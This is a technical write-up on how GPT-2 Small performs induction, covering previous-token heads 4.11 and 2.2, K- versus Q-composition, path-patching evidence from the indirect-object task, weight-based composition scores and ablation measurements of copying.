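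No published work seems to report how often GPT-2 Small's heads meet one condition but not the other, so the best evidence is from other models. Olsson and colleagues found that heads in their own models with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, and that the link was stronger among the highest-scoring heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) also reports a significant correlation between attention to the next token and copying it, but with a good deal of scatter. If GPT-2 Small is similar, attention predicts copying fairly well at the top of the ranking but poorly further down, where most of the 24 heads are.

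### Heads that attend to the earlier copy

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are easy to confuse with induction heads because they attend just one position earlier. From the second "cat", they attend to the first "cat", while an induction head attends to "moon". Wang and colleagues called them duplicate-token heads and scored them by average attention to position $i-T$, the third column in the table for "cat moon tax". Both were among the three highest-scoring heads in the model. An induction score mistakenly computed with an offset of $T$ instead of $T-1$ would rank these heads near the top and miss the actual induction heads.

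Duplicate-token heads perform a simpler operation than induction heads. To find the first "cat" from the second, a head only has to compare the current token with each earlier one. It doesn't need information about neighbouring tokens, so it doesn't depend on a previous-token head. Head 0.1 can therefore do this in the first layer, where heads ordinarily can't perform induction.

A duplicate-token head that copied the token it attends to would wrongly predict "cat" after "cat". Wang and colleagues suggested that these heads pass on the position of the earlier occurrence, but they hadn't examined the OV matrices to confirm it. An induction head that worked by Q-composition would need that position.

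Another head in this group, Head 0.10, shows a limit of testing on random tokens. In the IOI sentences, it attends from the second "John" to the first, though less sharply than 0.1 and 3.0, but it doesn't stand out on repeated random tokens. Wang and colleagues found that on web text it attends strongly to the current token and, if that token is a name that has occurred before, to the earlier occurrence. Few random tokens are names, so a test on random tokens can miss this behaviour. An induction head that worked only on names, or only on numbers, could get a low induction score for the same reason, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that some induction heads may specialise like this.

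### Later heads that raise the right token

The top 20 heads for copying include Heads 5.5 and 6.9, but also heads of a different kind. In the IOI task, Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 output "Mary", and Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Eight more heads in layers 9 to 11 are backups, most of which partly replace the name movers when those are removed. On repeated random tokens, which contain no indirect object, most of the name movers and their backups also raise the logit of the correct next token.

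The name movers are good at copying. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, passed it through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, but less than 20% of the time for an average head.

The name movers differ from induction heads in where they attend. The IOI sentence ends with "to", which also occurs earlier, in "went to the store", so an induction head at the end of the sentence should attend to "the". The name movers give 0.59 of their attention, on average, to the indirect object, which is "Mary" in this sentence and doesn't follow "to" anywhere.

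It is less clear how these heads find the right token on random repeats. Earlier heads may alter their queries so that these heads attend to "moon" in the first copy. Or they may attend to the current position, where an induction head has already written "moon", and strengthen that signal. The dot product would be high in both cases because it measures what a head writes, not where the information came from.

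In the first case, the name movers would meet both of Olsson and colleagues' conditions and so count as induction heads, even though an earlier head had done the matching. Some of the 24 heads that Li and colleagues counted could be like this. Attention and output scores can't distinguish a head that finds the match itself from one that uses an earlier head's match. To tell them apart, one has to change the earlier heads' outputs and see whether the later head still attends to the right place.

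## Tracing the link from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads

In the main experiment of this kind on GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues replaced what each earlier head sends to the keys of Heads 5.5 and 6.9, and found that Heads 4.11 and 2.2 had the largest effect. Judging how well this supports the two-head account requires a more exact statement of K-composition.

### Splitting an attention score into four terms

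The residual vector at a position is the sum of everything written there so far, so it is possible to separate out the contribution of one earlier head. Let $u_i$ be that head's output at position $i$ and $r_i$ everything else, so that $x_i = r_i + u_i$. Leaving out layer normalisation, biases and scaling, the induction head's score from position $i$ to position $j$ is then

$$(r_i+u_i)^T W_{QK}\,(r_j+u_j) = r_i^T W_{QK} r_j + r_i^T W_{QK} u_j + u_i^T W_{QK} r_j + u_i^T W_{QK} u_j$$

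The table applies this to "cat moon tax cat", where the earlier head is the previous-token head. The values are invented and add up to 8, the score for position 2 in the original example.

| Term | Earlier head enters through | What the term compares | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_4^T W_{QK} r_2$ | neither side | "cat" with "moon" | 1 |
| **$r_4^T W_{QK} u_2$** | **the key** | **"cat" with "preceding token: cat"** | **7** |
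| $u_4^T W_{QK} r_2$ | the query | "preceding token: tax" with "moon" | 0 |
| $u_4^T W_{QK} u_2$ | both sides | "preceding token: tax" with "preceding token: cat" | 0 |

If the earlier head attends entirely to the previous token, $u_j$ equals $W_{OV}x_{j-1}$, and the key term (in bold) becomes $r_i^T W_{QK}W_{OV}\,x_{j-1}$. The K-composition claim is that this term is large when the token at $j-1$ matches the token at $i$, and that it is the main reason the right position scores higher than the others. Wang proved that the key and query channels together limit the size of the term in which the head enters through both the query and the key, so that term isn't an independent channel.

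We can test this by changing what the previous-token head wrote at "moon" to "preceding token: dog". The key term should drop to 0 and the score to 1, so attention to "moon" should fall from 98% to about 5%, with most of the lost attention moving to the start marker. Changing what the same head wrote at the second "cat" should make almost no difference.

Because of the softmax, changing heads one at a time can understate their combined effect. If two previous-token heads each supplied half of the key term, for example, removing one would leave a score of 4.5, and "moon" would still get 61% of the attention.

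### The indirect object identification task

Wang and colleagues looked for this link in the IOI task, where the right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". They filled 15 templates with names from a list of 100 English first names, and with places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every name, place and object was a single token. Each template came in both name orders, so the repeated name was sometimes the first one and sometimes the second.

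The measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of sentences, but the right name's probability averaged only 49% because words such as "the" and "them" are also plausible. The logit difference is unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a head that only signals that a name should come next.

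Later heads use the induction heads' output at the second "John" to avoid repeating that name. Anything that stops Heads 5.5 and 6.9 from attending to "went" should therefore lower the logit difference.

### Path patching, step by step

Simply replacing a head's output would change everything downstream of it, including routes that have nothing to do with induction. Path patching limits the change to one route. To test whether a given earlier head, the sender, affects the keys of the induction heads, Wang and colleagues did the following:

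1. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a counterfactual one, which had the same template but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They saved the activations from both runs.
2. They ran the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the counterfactual run. They froze every other head at its original output, but let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute.
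3. From this run, they saved the keys that the induction heads would compute at "went", the token after the first "John".
4. They ran the original sentence once more, gave the induction heads the saved keys, and let the model compute everything after that as usual.
5. They compared the logit difference with its original value.

They did this for each possible sender and averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

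In the counterfactual sentence, "went" follows "Bob". A previous-token head therefore writes at that position that the preceding token is "Bob". The induction head's query still comes from "John", so it no longer matches the key at "went". Because the token "went", its position and the grammar stay the same, the new key differs from the old one only in the information about the names that the previous-token head wrote.

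Freezing the other heads excludes any route that passes through a third head. For example, Head 2.2 probably helps Head 4.11 locate the previous token, but this test doesn't measure that help. The test still includes routes through MLPs, so Head 2.2's output can pass through the MLPs in layers 2 to 4 before it reaches Head 5.5. The key term in the table is narrower because it includes only the earlier head's own output.

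### Heads 4.11 and 2.2

Two sender heads, 4.11 and 2.2, produced the main drops in logit difference. They also have the highest previous-token scores in the model, although the search did not use attention patterns. If a head's effect on logit difference were unrelated to its previous-token score, the chance of drawing this pair from the 60 heads in layers 0 to 4 would be 1 in 1,770.

Wang and colleagues show the size of these effects only as colours on a grid of heads. The closest figures come from a separate test, in which they kept just the 26 heads of their proposed IOI circuit and replaced all the others with their averages. They then removed heads from the circuit as well:

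| Removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.62 |
| Head 2.2 | 2.28 |
| Head 4.11 | 1.75 |
| Heads 2.2 and 4.11 | 1.31 |
| Heads 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 | 0.97 |

Removing the two previous-token heads roughly halves the circuit's logit difference. (This is approximate because the paper's main text implies a starting value of 3.10 instead of 2.62.) Removing head 4.11 reduces the logit difference about two and a half times as much as removing head 2.2, which fits the difference in how sharply they attend to the previous token. In the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the language-model analysis library TransformerLens, head 2.2 gives the previous token only 0.48 of its attention on repeated random sequences.

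Ablating both previous-token heads also hurts performance somewhat less than ablating all four induction heads, as expected if the previous-token heads act through the induction heads. But replacing a head's output with its average removes any information specific to the sentence, which could affect the values of the induction heads as well as their keys, so only path patching shows that the keys matter.

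Wang and colleagues count 26 heads in the circuit in their preprint, but 28 in the abstract listed by ICLR, the conference that published the paper in 2023. This difference doesn't seem to affect the link to the keys. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces the circuit's classes of heads and lists 2.2 and 4.11 as the only previous-token heads.

### The rival route through the query

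An induction head could also find "went" by Q-composition, in which its query uses the output of an earlier head. The earlier head supplies the position of the first "John", and the induction head attends to the next position. Olsson and colleagues reported signs of this in GPT-2 and called it "pointer arithmetic".

| | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| Where the earlier head writes | at "went" | at the second "John" |
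| What it attends to | the previous token | an earlier copy of the current token |
| What it copies | which token it was | where that token was |
| What the induction head matches | tokens | positions |

If the first "John" is at position $m$, the query term is $(W_{OV}\,p_m)^T W_{QK}\,p_j$, where $p_j$ is the position embedding at $j$. This term has to peak at $j = m+1$, whatever the tokens are.

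GPT-2 Small's duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0, are suited to the first half of this route. The second half looks harder, because neighbouring position vectors are nearly identical. The causal mask helps previous-token heads get around this, but it doesn't help an induction head find a position far back in the text, because the neighbours on both sides of that position are visible. Without a sharper position signal, such a head would tend to spread its attention over several words around the right one.

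Wang and colleagues also patched the queries of the induction heads at the second "John", and no earlier head had a significant effect. The counterfactual sentences suit this test because no name repeats in them. A head that normally points to the first "John" has nothing to point to, so the patch should remove the pointer.

The evidence for the null result is incomplete. The paper reports the result in one sentence, without figures. Wang and colleagues patched one sender at a time, so if Heads 0.1 and 3.0 both supplied the same position, either could have compensated when the other was patched. In a general treatment of path patching, *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) also warn that comparing average scores can hide effects, because increases on some inputs can cancel decreases on others.

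These problems apply equally to the keys, yet the same method found two heads there. On IOI sentences, K-composition is therefore clearly the larger route, though Q-composition may contribute a little. Olsson and colleagues published no data on their "pointer arithmetic" and didn't give the size of the model, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

### From the logit difference back to attention

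The patched keys affect the logit difference indirectly, through several steps. They change where heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend, which changes what these heads write at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it affects how much the name movers attend to each name.

A head uses its keys only to compute attention weights, so if new keys changed the answer, they must have changed the attention. How much the attention changed is unknown, and the logit difference isn't a good guide because the S-inhibition heads also receive information from the duplicate-token heads, which could make up for part of the lost information.

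The experiment can't measure copying, because the logit difference compares two names at the end of the sentence. An induction head that copied at the second "John" would raise the logit of "went" as the next word there. Wang and colleagues tested copying separately, on repeated random sequences, but did not change the previous-token heads in that test.

The "ninja turtle" intervention comes closer to connecting previous-token heads with copying, because changing where head 4.11 attended and doubling its output changed the model's next word. But it didn't test the induction heads' keys separately from their values.

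Wang and colleagues also acknowledged that, for lack of time, they didn't check the weights for K-composition. Later studies have examined the weights, including *Talking Heads* (2024), which uses Heads 4.11 and 5.5 as its example of K-composition.

The TransformerLens notebook tests how individual heads affect the model's choice between two names, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence about attention. It compares pairs of sentences that differ only in the second mention of a name, such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with "Mary gave". Across eight such prompts, the average logit difference in favour of the original answer is 3.55 before the swap and −3.55 after it. The notebook then copies parts of individual heads from the original run into the swapped one. Copying the attention patterns of heads 5.5 and 6.9 moves the answer substantially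 back towards the original, while copying their values has almost no effect.

This confirms that these heads affect the task through where they attend. But the two sentences are identical before the swapped name, and the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so the keys and values at every position before the name are the same in both runs. Copying the values at "and" or "went" couldn't have had any effect, and the change in attention must come from the query. The experiment therefore can't test whether head 4.11 affects the keys, and the notebook includes a caveat that it doesn't examine composition with an earlier head.

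### Tests closer to the induction head's attention

No one seems to have published an experiment on GPT-2 Small that replaces the output of Head 4.11 and measures how far an induction head's attention falls. The closest experiment edits the induction head instead. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split each of the model's weight matrices into 6,144 simple components, each reading one direction and writing another. In Head 5.5, they found a query component active on names and a key component active on tokens following names. Deleting this pair from the weights suppressed the head's attention from the second "John" to "went".

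A token such as "went" doesn't itself indicate that a name came before it. An earlier head has to add that information, so this key component is the kind K-composition predicts. But the test used only one sentence and doesn't identify which head supplied the information. The component is also too general to explain the whole pattern. In "When Mary and John went", the word "and" follows a name too, so the pair should favour "and" and "went" alike. The head needs more specific information to pick out the one that followed "John". Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method didn't isolate a component for "token after John".

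Path patching gives evidence about that more specific part because of the counterfactuals Wang and colleagues chose. Replacing "John" with "Bob" still leaves a name before "went", so any signal that encodes only that the preceding token is a name stays the same. The drop in logit difference must therefore come from information about which name it was.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues demonstrated this kind of blind spot with Head 5.6 of GPT-2 Small, on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-". The model continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Corrupting the head's input with noise reduced this to 82.5%, but giving the head a different number left it at 88.0%. The head seems to help the model detect that a number came before the hyphen, and swapping one number for another can't test this because a number is still there.

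Other methods measure the link as the model runs, without replacing anything. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) uses singular value decomposition to write each head's QK matrix as a sum of 64 simple matrices. For each attention score, it keeps only the largest positive contributions, usually 20 or fewer and often two or three. It then measures how much each earlier head wrote into the relevant directions, separately for the query position and the key position.

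This is close to measuring the key and query terms directly, with most of the background noise removed. On 256 IOI sentences, the earlier heads found this way generally included ones that researchers had already linked to the later head. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) also trace paths from a single run of the model and label each link as K-, Q- or V-composition. Their method recovered three such links for IOI in GPT-2 Small. A large contribution to a score is good evidence that the later head reads the earlier one's output. It doesn't show how much attention would remain without that contribution, because a high-scoring position can still receive far more attention than others after the softmax, even if its score drops a lot.

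Unlike the IOI experiments, two studies of other models measure the effect on copying. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B and nine from OLMo 1B, two language models with about a billion parameters each. Accuracy on artificial induction sequences fell to zero in both, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't lower it. But accuracy before the removal was only 4.05% for Pythia and 1.00% for OLMo, so there was little copying to lose. Removing whole heads also doesn't isolate their effect through the induction heads' keys.

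Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues isolated the link from a previous-token head to the keys of two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. They ran the model on ordinary web text and let only the previous-token head pass information from that text to the keys. Everything else that reached the keys came from an unrelated text. They then measured how closely the model's loss on each token matched the original, on a scale where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads don't matter. The result was 53.3%, so the previous-token head is a major source of the information the keys use in that model, but a good deal arrives by other routes.

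## Measuring the same link in the model's weights

Path patching connected Heads 4.11 and 2.2 to the keys of two induction heads, but only on one kind of sentence. The model's weights are the same for any text, so they provide a check that doesn't depend on a task. If Head 4.11 wrote only in directions that an induction head's keys don't read, direct K-composition between the two heads would be impossible. If the directions Head 4.11 writes in and the directions the keys read overlap far more than they would by chance, the model has a channel that K-composition could use.

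### The composition score

K-composition between an earlier head $h$ and a later head $h'$ works through the product $W_{QK}^{h'}W_{OV}^{h}$. Elhage and colleagues measured the size of this product with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A head with large weights would have a large product with almost any other head, so they divided by the norms of the two matrices:

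$$C = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h'}\,W_{OV}^{h}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h'}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h}\rVert_F}$$

This is the composition score for K-composition. It is 0 when nothing the earlier head writes can change the later head's attention through its keys. It can be 1 only if each matrix uses a single direction and the two directions are the same.

The score is easier to interpret after singular value decomposition, in which each of a matrix's 64 components reads one direction, writes one direction and has a strength, called its singular value. Wang proved that

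$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Here $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the $k$-th direction that the later head's keys read and the $\ell$-th direction that the earlier head writes. The weight $p_k$ is the $k$-th component's share of the later head's total squared strength, and $q_\ell$ is the equivalent share for the earlier head. The squared score is therefore a weighted average of squared cosines, and it is high when the strongest directions on both sides align. Because the formula uses $W_{QK}$ rather than $W_K$ alone, a key direction that no query matches has a strength near zero and gets almost no weight.

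In an invented example, the residual stream has only two dimensions. The earlier head writes with strength 3 along the horizontal axis and strength 1 along the vertical, so its weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The later head's keys read one direction with strength 2 and the perpendicular direction with strength 1, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

| The keys' stronger direction | Squared score | Score |
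|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 | 0.86 |
| At 45 degrees | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Vertical | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 | 0.51 |

Every row has the same strengths, and only the orientation changes. The squared score averages 0.5 over all orientations, which is the chance level in two dimensions.

The same reasoning works in $d$ dimensions. The squared cosines between a random direction and $d$ mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1, so by symmetry each has an expected value of $1/d$. A weighted average of them also has an expected value of $1/d$, whatever the weights. In GPT-2 Small, this makes the expected squared score 1/768, or 0.0013, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

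### The channel from Head 4.11 to Head 5.5

*Talking Heads* computed the score for pairs of heads that path patching had already shown to be connected in GPT-2 Small, and these pairs didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. One likely reason is that the score averages over 64 × 64 pairs of directions, which can hide a strong match in one of them. The paper therefore split the matrices into their components and scored them one at a time.

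This worked well for Q-composition and V-composition, where the weights alone were enough to find narrow channels that the model uses. One component of the S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components when paired with the QK matrix of the name mover 9.9. Two components of the duplicate-token head 3.0 also stood out when paired with an S-inhibition head. Deleting the highest-scoring component from a single S-inhibition head generally reduced the name mover's preference for attending to the right name by 7 to 14%, but had little effect for head 7.3.

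For Heads 4.11 and 5.5, no component stood out. The paper then concentrates on the other two kinds of composition and reports no intervention on this pair. The result is evidence against a channel dominated by one or two directions, but not against one spread across many directions.

Induction should also need a broad channel. If head 4.11 sent information about the preceding token along a single direction, that token would contribute one number to the key, the current token would contribute one number to the query, and the attention score would be their product. If "cat" were 1 and "dog" were 2 in both the key and the query, a query from "cat" would score 1 at a position after "cat" and 2 at a position after "dog", so the induction head would attend to the wrong place. With two directions, every token could have its own point on a circle and match itself best, but 50,257 points would be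 too close together to tell apart reliably. A single direction is enough for an S-inhibition head in the IOI task, which only has to indicate which of two names to avoid.

Franco and Crovella found that a few components often account for most of an attention score. This is compatible with a broad channel, because each match could use only a few components while different tokens use different ones.

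### Every pair of heads

Wang computed the score for every head in GPT-2 Small paired with every head in a later layer, which makes 9,504 pairs for each kind of composition. Wang first absorbed the fixed part of layer normalisation into the weights, leaving one scaling factor per position. This factor affects everything a head reads at that position equally, so it doesn't change the ranking of the earlier heads that write to that head.

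For K-composition, 55% of pairs scored at least two standard deviations above chance, and 34% scored at least two below. In a randomly initialised model of the same shape, the figures were 2% and 2%. Training therefore moves most pairs' scores well away from chance, so a score above chance is weak evidence that two heads form a circuit. For Q-composition, even more pairs (61%) scored at least two standard deviations above chance, yet Wang and colleagues, using path patching, found no head with a significant effect on the induction heads' queries.

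Many pairs pass because the chance distribution is very narrow. Averaging over thousands of pairs of directions evens out most of the random variation, so a small excess over chance is statistically extreme. Wang illustrated the distribution with the pair of Heads 4.7 and 8.10, whose squared score is 15.7 standard deviations above chance. The score itself is only about 0.043, compared with 0.036 for random orientations.

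Other trained pairs are a more useful baseline. Wang grouped the pairs by kind of composition and by the number of layers between the two heads, since heads in nearby layers tend to have more structure in common. A pair stands out if its score is far above its group's median, relative to the group's typical spread. For example, in a group with a median of 0.045 and a spread of 0.005, a score of 0.043 would be unremarkable even though it is far above chance, and a pair would need about 0.06 to stand out.

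Wang used the median because a few very strong pairs can distort the mean and standard deviation. Using the mean and standard deviation instead inflated the estimated spread by up to five times and removed 61% of the links. With the median and a cutoff meant to keep false positives to 5%, 1,051 of the 28,512 candidate links remained across the three kinds of composition.

### Head 4.11 comes first for all five induction heads

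Wang then looked up heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10, which have the highest induction scores. Of all the earlier heads, Head 4.11 has the highest K-composition score with each of them. Wang used the model's behaviour to choose which heads to look up, but computed the K-composition scores from the weights alone, so the ranking was not biased towards previous-token heads.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* also makes the choice of five heads look less arbitrary. It ranked all 144 heads by induction score on its own set of repeated random sequences, and the same five scored highest, between 0.85 and 0.94. The sixth, Head 10.1, scored only 0.47.

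Each induction head has between 60 and 84 earlier heads, so 4.11 is very unlikely to have ranked first five times by chance. But the five results aren't independent. If 4.11 wrote in directions that most later heads read, it would rank near the top for induction heads and for many others too. Ruling this out would also require ranking the later heads by their score with 4.11 and checking whether the induction heads come first.

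Wang also grouped the heads into communities, using an algorithm that finds sets of heads with many links among themselves. All five induction heads fell into the same community in each of ten runs. In the partition Wang analysed further, that community had 30 heads, including 4.11. This is weaker additional evidence than it may seem, because heads whose strongest link is to the same earlier head are likely to be grouped together anyway.

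The survey also covers the MLPs, which matter here because path patching left open the routes that run through them. Wang ranked the heads in each layer by how strongly they read from their top 200 MLP neurons. Four of the five induction heads ranked in the bottom three of the twelve heads in their layer, which suggests that they depend mainly on other heads. But of the 200 neurons most strongly linked to each induction head, 76 to 142 are in layer 4, whereas an even spread over the earlier layers would put at most 40 there. The layer 4 MLP runs just after Head 4.11, so some of that head's information may reach the induction heads' keys indirectly.

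### Comparing directions without their strengths

The composition score gives most weight to directions with large singular values. This is reasonable if residual stream vectors are spread evenly across all directions, but in practice they are concentrated in some of them, so a direction with a large singular value may carry little information on real text.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* drops the strengths altogether. It takes the 64-dimensional subspace that an earlier head can write to and the 64-dimensional subspace that a later head's keys can read from, and adds up the squared cosines between them:

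$$PK = \sum_{k=1}^{64}\sum_{\ell=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

The angles are now between perpendicular directions that span each subspace, and any such set of directions gives the same total. If the subspaces shared exactly ten directions and were otherwise perpendicular, the projection kernel would be 10. Its maximum is 64, and for two random subspaces it would average 64²/768, or 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1.

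The projection kernel ignores strengths, so it can't distinguish the best alignment from the worst in the two-dimensional example. Both heads there use the whole plane, so the kernel is 2 in every row of the table. The kernel also uses the key matrix without the query matrix, so it gives full weight to key directions that no query matches.

The paper first tested the measure on a two-layer model without MLPs. The projection kernel was large for only two pairs of heads, each linking one of the top two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for one of these pairs and small for the other, and it was fairly high for more of the unrelated pairs than the projection kernel was.

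In GPT-2 Small, the two measures of K-composition broadly agree across all pairs of heads, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlation drops to −0.11, partly because selecting pairs this way lowers it. The two lists of strongest pairs still differ considerably, so head 4.11's links to induction heads are more convincing because they are strong on both measures.

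The projection kernel also gives high values for links from Head 5.6 to induction heads. Head 5.6 puts 0.42 of its attention on the previous token, but path patching identified Head 2.2, not Head 5.6, as the second sender. A channel from Head 5.6 could exist in the weights but contribute little on IOI sentences, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The same ranking strengthens the doubt about Head 4.11's five first places. Heads 4.11 and 4.7 both have large overlaps with the keys of many later heads, but Head 4.7 isn't a previous-token head. Its most distinctive pattern is attending to the current token, which receives 0.36 of its attention on average, so it can't be supplying most of those later heads with information about the preceding token. A large overlap with an induction head's keys therefore doesn't show that a head does the job the two-head account requires.

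The paper also compared how well the measures rank known heads. It labelled 36 of the 144 heads, mostly with roles from the IOI study, and ranked all pairs by each measure. It calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to 1 if labelled heads fill the top of the list. For K-composition, the projection kernel scored 0.451 and the composition score 0.352. Since a quarter of the heads have labels, a random ranking would score roughly 0.25, so both measures are better than chance but far from reliable. The score also rises when labelled heads rank highly, whether or not the right ones are paired.

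### A possible channel and a working one

Even a perfect measure of overlap would not capture the most important part of the two-head account, which is that "cat" in the query matches "preceding token: cat" in the key. Rotating the query side of $W_{QK}$ would scramble which tokens match which but leave every norm in the composition score's formula unchanged. A head that systematically attended to the wrong positions could therefore have exactly the same score with Head 4.11 as Head 5.5 does.

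Whether the model uses a channel that the weights allow depends on what the earlier head attends to, which of that head's directions carry information on a given text, and how large the other contributions to the attention score are.

A link can also be important when the overlap is small. Wang and colleagues found by path patching that Heads 5.8 and 5.9 affect the S-inhibition heads through the S-inhibition heads' keys. But the projection kernel between induction heads and those keys is small, and no link between them is among the 30 strongest for K-composition.

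Because of these gaps, the weight measurements need causal tests alongside them. Path patching covered the keys of Heads 5.5 and 6.9 but not those of 5.1, 7.2 or 7.10. For those three heads, the evidence linking their keys specifically to Head 4.11 comes mainly from the weights, so it is weaker.

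## What copying survives when the heads are removed

The weights give Head 4.11 a channel to the keys of all five induction heads, but we can't tell from them how much copying depends on it. Wang tested this more directly by removing heads and measuring how well the model still predicted a repeated sequence. Removing Head 4.11 alone made little difference, but removing it together with 24 other heads stopped most of the copying.

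### Induction gain

Wang again used blocks of 128 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is the model's average loss on the first block minus its average loss on the copy. Over 32 prompts, the intact model's gain was

$$G = L_{\text{first}} - L_{\text{copy}} = 12.61 - 0.21 = 12.40 \text{ nats}$$

The effect of an intervention is the share of this gain that it destroys. Damage that raises both losses equally leaves the gain unchanged.

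Wang removed each head by mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with the same average vector at every position. Wang compared each set of heads with five random control sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. The last column of the table shows how much each removal raised the loss on a sample of ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection.

| Heads removed | Gain destroyed | Control sets, median | Control sets, highest | Added loss on the Pile (nats) |
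|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 4.11 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.03 |
| The five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.09 |
| 24 other heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% | 0.21 |
| The same 24 and Head 4.11 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 0.31 |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 0.51 |

The five induction heads are the ones with the highest induction scores. Wang grouped heads by composition score, and the 30 heads are the community that contained those five.

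Removing the five induction heads leaves 39% of the gain, but because loss is logarithmic, the model's predictions can still get much worse. The loss on the copy rises to 7.65 nats, so the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) falls from 81% to about 1 in 2,100. That is still 24 times better than a uniform guess. The average doesn't show how the surviving copying is distributed across tokens. The model might give every right token a probability of about 1 in 2,100, or copy about 40% of the tokens perfectly and the rest not at all.

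The 1.9% drop from removing Head 4.11 is 0.24 nats, which would lower the typical probability from 81% to 64% if the loss on the first block stayed the same. Each layer 4 control head had a smaller effect when removed, but the model still copies well without Head 4.11.

With all 30 heads removed, the loss is 12.41 nats on the first block and 11.76 on the copy. The first block is about as hard to predict as before, so the gain shrinks because copying stops. Removing the heads also raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by 40%. Some of this increase is expected, because ordinary text also contains repeats. The paper doesn't report the increase on ordinary text for the control sets, so it is unclear how much comes from removing these particular heads and how much from removing a fifth of the model's heads.

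A long repeated block is also only one way to test copying. In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of 500 tokens in random order, followed by one token from the middle of the list. The models strongly favoured the token that had followed it in the list. Blocking the attention of the roughly 5% of heads with high induction scores eliminated this preference. Blocking the same number of other heads in the same layers had a much smaller effect. Mistry and colleagues trained these models themselves, using GPT-2's design, and there seems to be no equivalent test on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small.

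### Why 25 heads matter more than 24 and one

Removing the 24 other heads reduces the gain by 13.5% and removing Head 4.11 alone reduces it by 1.9%, a total of 15.4%. Removing all 25 together reduces it by 72.9%, nearly five times as much. Removing Head 4.11 eliminates 1.9% of the original gain when every other head is working, but 59.4% when the 24 are already gone. Head 4.11 and some of the 24 must therefore compensate for each other when either is removed.

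Removing the 25 heads reduces copying more than removing the five induction heads does, even though the 25 include none of those five. The two-head account predicts this if the 25 include the main previous-token heads, because induction heads can't find the right position without previous-token information.

Head 2.2 is an obvious candidate for 4.11's backup, since path patching found that both affect the keys of induction heads. But it is uncertain whether 2.2 is one of the 24 heads. Wang names only two of them in the text, 9.6 and 9.9, which are name movers from the IOI task. Both are in a later layer than every induction head on the list, so their output can't reach those heads. They could still compensate for a missing previous-token head by strengthening a weakened prediction afterwards. The results therefore don't show whether the backup comes before the induction heads, after them,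 or both.

Removing one random set of 24 heads destroyed 36.1% of the gain, so the 13.5% destroyed by removing the group's own 24 is no evidence that they matter by themselves. That random set may have included some induction heads, however. The most useful missing control would be to remove Head 4.11 together with 24 random heads. If that destroyed much less than 72.9% of the gain, it would confirm that the group's 24 heads in particular compensate for the loss of Head 4.11.

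### How heads cover for one another

Heads can compensate for one another's removal without changing what they do. In the "cat moon tax cat" example, suppose Head 4.11 and another previous-token head each add 6 to the attention score for "moon", and everything else adds 1. As before, the start marker scores 4 and the other positions score 0.

| Head removed | Score for "moon" | Attention to "moon" |
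|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13 | over 99.9% |
| Head 4.11 | 7 | 95% |
| The other head | 7 | 95% |
| Both | 1 | 5% |

Either head is enough for the induction head to find "moon", so removing one of them costs almost nothing.

The final softmax has a similar effect. If the right token's logit is 20 above that of every other token, the loss is close to zero. Cutting the lead to 15 adds 0.02 nats, cutting it to 10 adds another 1.2, and cutting it to 5 adds another 4.6. The first heads removed can therefore seem unimportant even if each contributes as much to the logit as the later ones.

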